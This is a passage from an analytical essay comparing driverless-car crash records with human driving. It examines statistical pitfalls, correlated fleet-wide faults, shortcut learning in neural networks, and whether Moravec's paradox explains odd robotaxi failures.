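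The automated vehicles' crashes were more likely than the matched human drivers' crashes to have happened at dawn or dusk (odds ratio 5.25, interval 2.55 to 10.79) or during a turn (1.99, interval 1.42 to 2.78), and less likely to have happened in rain (0.34). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt slowly to changing light, and that turning across traffic requires an understanding of other drivers that the software lacks.

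These explanations are plausible, but the design cannot show that automated vehicles are more dangerous than people in either situation, because every vehicle in the data had crashed and the comparison didn't account for miles driven. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 10 crashes at dusk and 90 in daylight, while automated cars have 5 and 15. The odds ratio for dusk is then 3, even though the automated cars crash half as often as people at dusk, because they crash only one-sixth as often in daylight.

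Matching crashes by time of day should remove most differences in light, so the estimate for dawn and dusk depends on the differences that remain. In the unmatched data, which also include cars with driver-assistance systems, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes (3.5%) than of human-driven vehicles' crashes (4.9%). The records also include crashes that happened while a person was driving the automated vehicle, as was the case in 72% of the crashes where an automated vehicle hit a human-driven one from behind.

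Teoh and colleagues also lacked mileage data when they looked at darkness. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers did not treat this difference as evidence of a higher risk, because robotaxis may do more of their driving at night. Neither study establishes that driverless cars are weaker at dusk or in turns, but both possibilities are worth testing.

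### Other companies' records

The good averages are Waymo's, and there is no reason to assume that other robotaxis match them. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that other companies do not share their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate meaningful crash rates for them. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, nearly all in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data.

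The limited data on Tesla's robotaxis are less encouraging. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or about one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

This comparison is rough because the mileage is an estimate and the 14 crashes include contacts at 1 or 2 mph that a human driver might never report. In a more serious crash, a car driving straight ahead hit a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot separate minor crashes from serious ones, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. Tesla's rate of crashes worth reporting to the police could be well above the human rate or fairly close to it.

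### How people crash

Between 2005 and 2007, American researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, interviewed the people involved and assigned each crash a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018) warns that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. The researchers assigned it to a driver in 94% of the crashes, which break down as follows.

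| Critical reason | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | 41% | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly |
| Decision error | 33% | Driving too fast, misjudging a gap, wrongly assuming what someone else will do |
| Performance error | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor control of direction |
| Non-performance error | 7% | Mostly falling asleep |
| Other | 8% | |

Recognition errors roughly correspond to failures of perception in a driverless car, and decision errors to failures of prediction and planning. But a human recognition error is typically a failure to look at something the driver would have understood at once. A driverless car constantly scans in every direction, and in most of the explained cases it had detected the hazard but misjudged what it meant. Consistent with this, Abdel-Aty and Ding found that inattention or poor driving behaviour accounted for 19.8% of human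 crashes and 1.8% of those involving automated vehicles or driver-assistance systems.

The survey is old and left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., so it probably understates the role of alcohol and tiredness. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) attributes 11,904 deaths in 2024, or 30% of all American traffic deaths, to crashes involving alcohol-impaired driving. Tiredness is harder to measure because police have no test for it. NHTSA's figure for drowsy driving is 1% to 2% of crashes, injuries and deaths. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) used in-depth investigations to model how often officers miss it, and estimated that it was involved in 17.6% of fatal crashes. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, calls that estimate probably the best available in its *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026).

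Waymo's benchmark for the average human driver therefore includes drunk and exhausted people. A correction generous to human drivers would remove 30% of serious crashes for alcohol and another 17.6% for drowsiness, assuming that the two never overlap and that such drivers cover almost no miles. The human crash rate would then fall to 52% of its present level, and Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would become about 90%. This is only a rough guide because the percentages come from fatal crashes nationwide, but alcohol and fatigue do not seem to explain most of Waymo's advantage.

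### The attentive driver and the child in Santa Monica

Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober, alert and watching the road, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers and simulates them instead. Waymo (2026) describes two of its models. The older, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), estimates when such a driver would react to a threat. The newer, ReD (Reference Driver), also simulates how the driver updates their beliefs about what others will do and chooses between braking and swerving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research behind ReD. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo.

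A collision on 23 January 2026 shows why the choice of model matters. At about 8:30 that morning, an empty Waymo car was driving away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked round to the front and ran out between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

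Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph. A fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo did not name the model.

Koopman, the critic of Cruise's robotaxi, objects in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that the comparison begins too late. He argues that a careful driver would have slowed down for the chaos of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and would never have needed an emergency stop. He notes that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release its video so that others could see what the child was doing before she appeared.

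Some arithmetic supports Koopman. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one going just under 16 mph. The car was in a 25 mph zone, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact. Had the car still been going 15 mph and braked as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The human driver in Waymo's model loses much less speed and would have had to be going about 10 mph to stop in time, but plenty of parents drive that slowly past a school queue.

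Waymo's claim and Koopman's can both be true. At 17 mph the software probably did react better than a person could have, but a more cautious driver might have been going slower. NIEON mainly models a driver's reaction, so it can't show whether the car was cautious enough. ReD can, in principle, represent a driver who anticipates trouble, and it would be useful to know what speed it predicts for such a driver beside that queue. NHTSA said it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

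### Do the mistakes differ in kind?

The argument from driverless cars to other AI systems depends on the cars' failures differing in kind from human ones, but several are the same kind of mistake humans make, judged by what the vehicle did. For example, human drivers in the United States also illegally pass stopped school buses, an estimated tens of millions of times a year. School-transport officials produce these estimates by asking bus drivers to count the passes they see on one day and scaling up.

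Even 20 million violations a year would be about six for every million miles that Americans drive. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars by November 2025. Gioino puts the cars' mileage in the city at 6.34 million through September of that year, so the rate was roughly three per million miles. But the rate may have been higher for a few months if the violations were bunched together, and the district may not have seen all of them. A fair comparison would use the rate per bus encountered, which nobody has published. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses more or less often than people do.

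People also drive into floods, often enough that the National Weather Service has long run a campaign with the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown". They hit barriers and other fixed objects too. Teoh and colleagues counted 28,914 such crashes by human drivers in the same cities and years as Waymo's driving, even with freeways excluded.

Few of those crashes became national news. The same data count 4,895 times that a human driver was involved in a fatal crash, yet Teoh and colleagues felt safe assuming that no fatal driverless crash had gone unreported, because one would have drawn so much media attention. They add that the best-known driverless crashes may not be representative. News coverage makes robotaxis seem odder than they are, because it includes most of the strange things they do and almost none of the strange things human drivers do.

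But people and driverless cars can make the same mistake for different reasons. People who pass a school bus often do so because they have not noticed it, are in a hurry or do not know the law. It is much harder to imagine a sober, patient driver stopping for the bus and then driving round it while its lights are still flashing, as the Waymo car in Atlanta did. Similarly, few alert drivers with a clear view would hit a pickup truck being towed. NHTSA also judged Waymo's barrier collisions by the standard of a competent driver.

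The claim that attentive drivers seldom make these mistakes is a judgement. There seems to be no study that counts how often they do, but the evidence on human crashes makes the claim plausible. Much of the variation in human driving comes from who is driving and what state they are in. The same person can handle a junction safely a thousand times and then miss a cyclist there after a bad night's sleep. A driverless car doesn't get tired or look at its phone, so its mistakes depend more on the situation and the software version. If it misreads a scene once, it is likely to misread a very similar scene again.

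The two towed-truck collisions fit this pattern, whereas one human driver hitting the pickup would be little evidence that the next driver would too. So there is a reasonable case that some driverless failures differ in kind from human ones, but it depends less on what the cars did than on how closely they were monitoring the road at the time and how reliably other cars repeat the mistake.

### One fault in a thousand cars

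When cars share the same fault, the pattern of failures changes even if the average stays the same. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars, in which each car meets one lane closure a night and has a 1% chance of driving into it. In the first fleet, the errors are independent, as they would roughly be for 1,000 different people. In the second, every car has the same fault, which is triggered by a condition that occurs on 1% of nights, such as an unusual type of sign, so all the cars fail on the same nights.

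The expected number of failures is the number of cars multiplied by each car's chance of failing. This is 10 a night for both fleets, whether or not the cars fail together.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per night | 10 | 10 |
| Nights with no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Nights with more than 20 failures | About 1 in 660 | 1 in 100 |
| Nights with all 1,000 cars failing | Practically never | 1 in 100 |

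Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, because cars meet different closures from different angles. For *n* cars that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two cars. If faults are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 3 failures a night. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, so in a large fleet even a weak tendency to fail together produces much bigger clusters of failures.

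Waymo's closed-lane failures were clustered in this way. Rivers counted eleven over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November 2026, or about one every four days. If failures were independent and happened at that rate, the chance of seven or more on a given day, as happened on 18 May, would be about one in 55 million. The rate in May may have been higher, since the software was different, but even at ten times the autumn rate the chance would be only about 2%.

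Errors can cluster for reasons other than shared software. A badly placed sign can mislead many human drivers on the same night, and some will follow the car in front into a closed lane. Several of Waymo's cars may have met the same confusing closure. But cars running the same software vary much less than human drivers do. People differ in eyesight, experience and caution, so a layout that misleads some of them usually leaves others unaffected.

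A good record is also less reassuring when cars can share faults. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a Poisson model, which treats crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for most ordinary crashes, many of which begin with another driver's mistake, but it would understate the uncertainty about faults shared by the whole fleet. Of the two imaginary fleets, the first would have about 600 failures over 60 nights, while the second would have a 55% chance of having none.

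## Does shortcut learning explain the failures?

Many cars can fail together because they share software, but that doesn't explain how the fault got into the software. One proposed explanation is shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a cue that merely happened to work in training. If so, odd failures are a normal by-product of machine learning, and other AI systems that learn from examples should have them too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case for this explanation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with photographs rather than cars.

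### How training rewards a wrong cue

The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

The training program shows the network a picture, and the network gives a probability for each possible answer. The program then calculates the loss, a number that is higher when the network gave the right answer a lower probability. It slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in a way that would have reduced the loss, then moves on to the next picture.

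The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that is only guessing gives 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the adjustments make it respond to position, and this raises the probability to 99%, the loss falls to 0.01. Learning about points and curves as well could then reduce it by at most another 0.01. The loss does not favour shape over position. Geirhos and colleagues note that it encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

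This happened with the stars and moons. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position no longer predicted shape.

An ordinary test could not have revealed this. Researchers usually split one collection of examples at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. This catches a network that has only memorised its training pictures. But the stars in the test pictures are in the same corners as those in the training pictures, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same answers, however many test pictures are added from the same source.

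The network could also have counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Varying the sizes would expose that rule, but a network using the position rule would still classify every image correctly. A test therefore reveals a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut depends on, and the tester may not have thought of that cue. So a system can cope with many kinds of distribution shift and still fail badly on another.

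Cues on real roads are rarely perfect, but a model's reliance on a nearly perfect cue can be just as hard to detect. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 vehicles move in the direction they face, and the other is being towed at an angle. A rule that every vehicle moves in the direction it faces is then right 99.9% of the time. A random test of 1,000 vehicles has a 37% chance of including no angled tow. If it includes one, the rule makes a single error and still scores 99.9%.

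Shortcuts also turn up in systems meant for real use. Geirhos and colleagues describe software that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

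### Texture, places and poses

The best-known comparisons of human and machine vision date from 2018 to 2021, and the networks they tested are now outdated. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Standard image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, did the same task.

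When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1%. The other three networks in the main comparison also matched the texture more often than the shape, though AlexNet matched the shape 42.9% of the time.

ImageNet seems to have encouraged the preference for texture. A version of ResNet-50 limited to tiny patches, nine pixels across, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Such patches contain almost no information about overall shape. The researchers then gave every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The patch-based network, trained and tested on these images, scored only 10% on the same measure. The full network, trained on the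 same images, relied on shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Its design had not changed, so the original preference for texture must have come largely from the training data.

Networks can also learn to use backgrounds as cues. Networks trained mostly on images of cows on grass often fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People use context too, and recognise objects faster where they expect them, but they do much better than networks when the usual context is missing.

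Small engineered changes to an image can make software mistake a cat for a dog, perhaps partly by altering cues that people cannot see. One defence, adversarial training, adds images altered in this way to the training data. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested five versions of ResNet-50 that had received different amounts of this training. More of it made the networks rely more on shape, as people do, but cope worse with random image damage. Turning the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. People still easily recognise a chair on its side, so the networks had become more human-like in their use of shape but not in general.

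### Measuring whether two systems make the same errors

Two systems can be equally accurate and still get different images wrong. Error consistency measures how far they err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculated it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between people:

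*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement, the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. *E* is the agreement expected if their errors were independent. For systems with accuracies *p* and *q*, *E* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose two classifiers each get 90% of 1,000 images right. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the images, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each makes 100 errors, and their actual agreement depends on how many of those errors they share.

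| Images both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

The classifiers agree on 80% of the images even when they never make the same mistake, so raw agreement can make very different systems look alike. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if it gave the rest independently. A kappa of 0.5 therefore corresponds to one classifier copying half its answers.

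Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, the extent to which two observers make errors on the same images, with 0 meaning no more overlap than chance would produce. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, it averaged 0.33 between one person and another, but only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was, but the two networks had a consistency of 0.71 with each other.

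Low error consistency is good evidence that two systems work differently, but high consistency doesn't prove that they work the same way. A difference in accuracy also limits how high the measure can go. In an experiment with black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%. Even if a network with that accuracy had misclassified every image that a person did, its error consistency with that person could not have exceeded 0.56. Two equally accurate people could in principle reach 1. Some of the gap between people and networks can therefore reflect how many errors they make rather than which ones.

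Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data with this problem in mind and added confidence intervals, which earlier studies had often left out. The gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks did not. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and accuracies around 75%, no higher than 90%, because very accurate systems make too few errors to compare. That limit would make it hard to apply the measure to driverless cars, which get nearly everything right.

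They reanalysed data from the 2021 study, in which Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and blurred or rotated photographs. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. But they still made errors on different images than people did, although this difference had narrowed for some of the networks trained on the most data.

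The study also tested whether shared training data could explain why networks make the same errors. If networks learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs, the errors of two different designs trained on one collection should match more closely than those of two copies of one design trained on different collections. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with a differently designed network trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on the painting-style images. The pattern did not hold clearly for silhouettes, where the figures were 0.71 and 0.67. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the shortcut explanation, because the researchers tested a prediction derived from it.

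### Have larger models closed the gap?

On some tasks, they have. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, asked nine models from 2017 to 2025 to describe 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social behaviour. They scored each description by how close its meaning was to that of the best of 20 human descriptions. The older models did worse on the film scenes than the lowest-ranked people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 did about as well as the highest-ranked people, and had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing objects. The newer models also did well on 100 images that had never been online, so having seen the pictures before doesn't explain their results.

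One remaining difference was that the newer models sometimes depended on different parts of the picture than people did. The researchers tested this by covering a third of each image at a time and measuring how much the description changed. The measure is rough, because it uses only three regions per image, but it suggests that a model can give a human-like answer for partly different reasons.

Models have had more trouble with shapes that lack familiar content. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) used 6,874 images of scenes whose contents together formed a larger hidden shape. GPT-4o named the shape in 15% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even though the prompt told them to look for one. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested did much better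 with the outlines of recognisable objects than with abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect with both. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

The evidence on error patterns also comes from older models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted images by how hard people found them and compared three families of network. Models trained on images together with text, such as CLIP and BLIP, made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's. The models also did very well on some types of distortion and very badly on others, while people's accuracy varied less. This is uneven competence in the sense used here, but CLIP and BLIP are several years old.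 *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) reached a similar result with six tests of chart reading, but the model with the most human-like errors was GPT-4V, which is also old.

The preference for texture, at least, is not inevitable in machine learning. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) summarises research showing that it varies with a model's design, training and language input, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to the training moved image models markedly towards shape. Lu and colleagues changed only how the training pictures looked, starting with blurred images that had weak colour and only the strongest contrasts, then gradually sharpening them to imitate how a child's eyesight develops. One version of ResNet-50 trained this way classified images by shape 70% of the time,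 up from 34%, and its accuracy rose slightly. Another reached 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

These experiments make it plausible that a driving system would learn shortcuts, but they can't show which ones. A driverless car's sensors record a continuous scene rather than a single photograph, and its lidar measures shape directly. A bias toward texture in photographs may therefore have little effect on its driving, while other cues, such as the direction a vehicle faces or the lanes on a map, may matter much more.

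### The explanation applied to the cars

A driving failure counts as shortcut learning only if the part of the software at fault learned its behaviour from examples, relied on a cue that worked in training, and failed because that cue stopped working. The public record does not establish all three conditions for any of the seven cases.

The towed pickup comes closest to a case of shortcut learning, since the software may have learned that vehicles move in the direction they face. But engineers could have programmed the same assumption, and the car would have behaved the same way. Waymo did not specify in its filing whether the prediction was learned or which cues the software used.

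Shortcut learning could also explain the collisions with chains and gates. An open driveway with clear ground beyond it is nearly always passable, so a system could do well in training while giving little weight to a thin line across the gap. But an engineer could also have set a detection threshold too high. Waymo's software update could have retrained the system, changed the threshold or added a rule, so the update alone doesn't identify the cause.

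Shortcut learning might also explain some of the failures at freeway closures. Lanes shown on the map are almost always open, so a car that relied heavily on the map would seldom be wrong. But Waymo said only that its cars in Phoenix had not recognised the ramp closure signs, which could mean that they had seen too few signs of that kind. In the Bay Area, the cars may have recognised the closure but given priority to another hazard.

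Shortcut learning doesn't explain the other four cases well. A learned prediction may have helped trigger the school-bus fault, but the underlying problem was conflicting goals. According to Waymo, the car on the flooded road also detected the hazard but then took the wrong action.

Uber's faults came from its engineers' decisions. One decision was to give pedestrians no explicit goal away from a crosswalk. This resembles a shortcut, since in some places most people cross at crosswalks, but people chose it and could see it in the design. Cruise's learned prediction of the woman's path was correct until another car hit her, and the dragging had other causes.

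At most three of the seven cases look like shortcut learning, and even those could have other explanations. People can easily propose a misleading cue after almost any failure, so the explanation is convincing only if it predicts further failures, as it did in the 2021 experiments. Nobody outside the companies can run that kind of test on their cars.

### Rival explanations

A system may simply have been trained on too few examples of a rare situation to learn anything useful about it. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two such situations in a driving simulator: broken traffic lights and unexpected obstacles. They added written rules for inferring these situations from the behaviour of other cars. For example, if several cars change lanes at the same place and there is no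 junction nearby, something is probably blocking the road. The rules correctly identified lights and obstacles that the learned system had got wrong.

A rule like that might help a car notice a closed freeway lane, since the traffic ahead would be merging out of it. But Kimbrell and colleagues go further and blame over-reliance on machine learning for the lack of cars that can drive themselves everywhere. The investigated failures give little support to this claim. Written rules and procedures contributed to both cases in which someone was badly hurt, because the people who wrote them had not foreseen the circumstances either.

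Missing data and shortcut learning often go together. If angled tows are rare in the data, training does little to teach a network to use anything beyond the direction a vehicle faces. The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Another million miles of ordinary driving will add a few angled tows, but the misleading cue will still give the right answer in nearly all the new examples. Correcting a shortcut requires examples chosen so that the cue gives the wrong answer, as texture did in the painting-style images.

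Ordinary hardware and software faults can also produce strange behaviour without any learned cue. A camera can drift out of alignment, a lidar connection can fail at certain temperatures, and an insect on a lens can look like a huge obstacle. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such faults in 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, with false perceptions inserted into 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, phantom objects, blind areas and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The results show that a car's behaviour may be a poor clue to the origin of a fault. They can't show how common these errors are on real roads, because the researchers chose how often to insert them.

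The towed-truck collisions are some evidence against a random hardware fault, since a dirty lens or loose cable would be unlikely to affect two cars within minutes. But they don't show whether the cause was a learned shortcut, a lack of training examples or an assumption written into the software, because both cars would have shared any of these.

Waymo could replay the encounter in simulation and change one thing at a time. If the error grew steadily with the pickup's angle, and also appeared with other vehicles moving sideways, the software was probably relying on the direction a vehicle faced to predict its path. If the error appeared only with tow trucks, a lack of training examples would be a more likely cause. Engineers could also give the planning software the pickup's true path. If the car still hit the pickup, the faulty prediction would not be the only problem.

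### People use shortcuts too

Animals and people also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, although rats have poor colour vision. Students who memorise a textbook can do better in a multiple-choice exam than those who try to understand it, and then do badly when the questions change.

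Human drivers also depend on cues that are usually right. They assume that a car with its indicator on will turn, and that one in a turning lane won't go straight on. So learning a shortcut isn't enough to make a machine's pattern of strengths and weaknesses alien. That would happen only if the machine used cues that people don't, or if it lacked the other knowledge that usually lets people notice when a cue has stopped working.

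The pneumonia software relied on a metal token, a cue no doctor would use to diagnose pneumonia. The towed pickup is different, because people also expect vehicles to go where they point. If Waymo's software relied on the direction the pickup was pointing, its mistake was to keep doing so when the tow truck was in plain view.

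## Does Moravec's paradox explain them?

A person who saw the tow truck would know without thinking where the pickup was going. AI researchers have found since the 1960s that effortless abilities like this are among the hardest to build. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. If it explains the driverless-car failures, other AI systems should also have trouble with things people find easy, whatever data they were trained on.

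### What the early researchers noticed

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes where the observation came from. By 1965 computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

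Marvin Minsky had met the same difficulty at MIT. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes a robot that needed hundreds of small programs to build towers from children's blocks. One unexpected problem was stopping it from reusing blocks that were already part of the tower, a rule that seems too obvious to mention to a person. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best" and warned against trusting offhand judgements about which human abilities are simple.

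Another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, thought that early AI researchers had chosen the wrong examples of intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002) he observed that they had favoured tasks that highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as playing chess and proving theorems, and ignored what a four-year-old does easily, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair.

### The evolutionary argument

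Moravec argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine the parts of the brain used for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but they had no competition until computers. They overlook the older skills because everyone has them.

He later pictured human abilities as a landscape, in a passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power rises like water and covers the low ground first.

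Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a refined version of this argument, in which a skill that is hard to automate must be old and must also have mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction. The second condition is needed because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil adds that evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in the genome. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Evolution could only have refined the brain's general design and how it learns. This would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in months, while Waymo's software had millions of miles to learn from.

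On this view, human abilities are uneven too. The 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that they seem general only because they define generality by their own abilities. A machine's abilities could therefore seem strange to people without being any more uneven than theirs.

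### Applying the paradox to driving

Driverless cars have mastered steering, lane keeping and braking, the skills that should have held them back if perception and movement were the main obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that robots began to drive long distances fast in the 1990s, as researchers' computers became about 100 times more powerful.

Driving may be an unusually easy physical task for a machine. The software controls only steering, acceleration and braking, while a robot hand has to coordinate many joints and control how hard it grips. Lidar measures distances directly, so the software doesn't have to infer them from images. Engineers also designed roads to make driving simple.

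The cars have more trouble determining how an object or signal should affect their next move. The car in San Antonio detected the floodwater but kept going, and cars that had stopped for school buses drove off while the lights were still flashing. Moravec's wider version of the paradox covers these failures, because he counted common sense among computers' great weaknesses and gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

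The evolutionary argument is less convincing here. Traffic cones and school-bus stop arms are much too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them, and learner drivers have to be taught some of the rules. A defender could reply that people understand a row of cones through older abilities, such as recognising a barrier and guessing that somebody put it there on purpose. That is plausible, but a defender could trace almost any everyday skill to an ancient one after the fact. People also drive into floods, although deep water is surely among the oldest hazards in the seven cases.

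### Which tasks get counted

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines. Researchers tend to discuss the tasks on which the two differ. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

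An example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then 0.6, so a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If researchers ignore the 80 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 20 is −1, and Moravec's paradox appears to hold without exception.

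Driving includes tasks of all four kinds.

| | Easy for attentive people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for driverless cars** | Staying in a marked lane | Watching in every direction for hours |
| **Hard for driverless cars** | Understanding that a row of cones closes a lane | Avoiding a child who runs out between vehicles |

The failures at the cones are the ones people find odd. Some of the seven explained cases probably became public because they were embarrassing, and a failure is more embarrassing when people find the task easy. Cases selected this way would seem to support Moravec's paradox even if there were no general relation between how hard tasks are for cars and how hard they are for people, so they are weak evidence for it.

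An earlier blog post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, also argues that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest. It accepts Moravec's original observation as a useful warning that tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for machines. It rejects only the popular version, in which people and machines have opposite strengths.

One reader of the post replied that computer vision still fell short of people's instant understanding of an image, and that closing the gap was still too expensive for uses such as self-driving cars. Another suggested that each ability has its own scale of difficulty, and that human performance covers only a narrow band of each scale. A machine will usually be far above or below that band, so large contrasts are normal. But within one ability, tasks that are harder for people could still be harder for machines, just as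 heavy rain makes it harder for both to see.

Erdil also thinks human and machine difficulty are related, and proposes a way to predict which tasks machines will master first. If the best people are far better at a task than the typical person with similar training, evolution has probably not refined that skill much, and machines should master it relatively early. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

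### Mathematics and laundry

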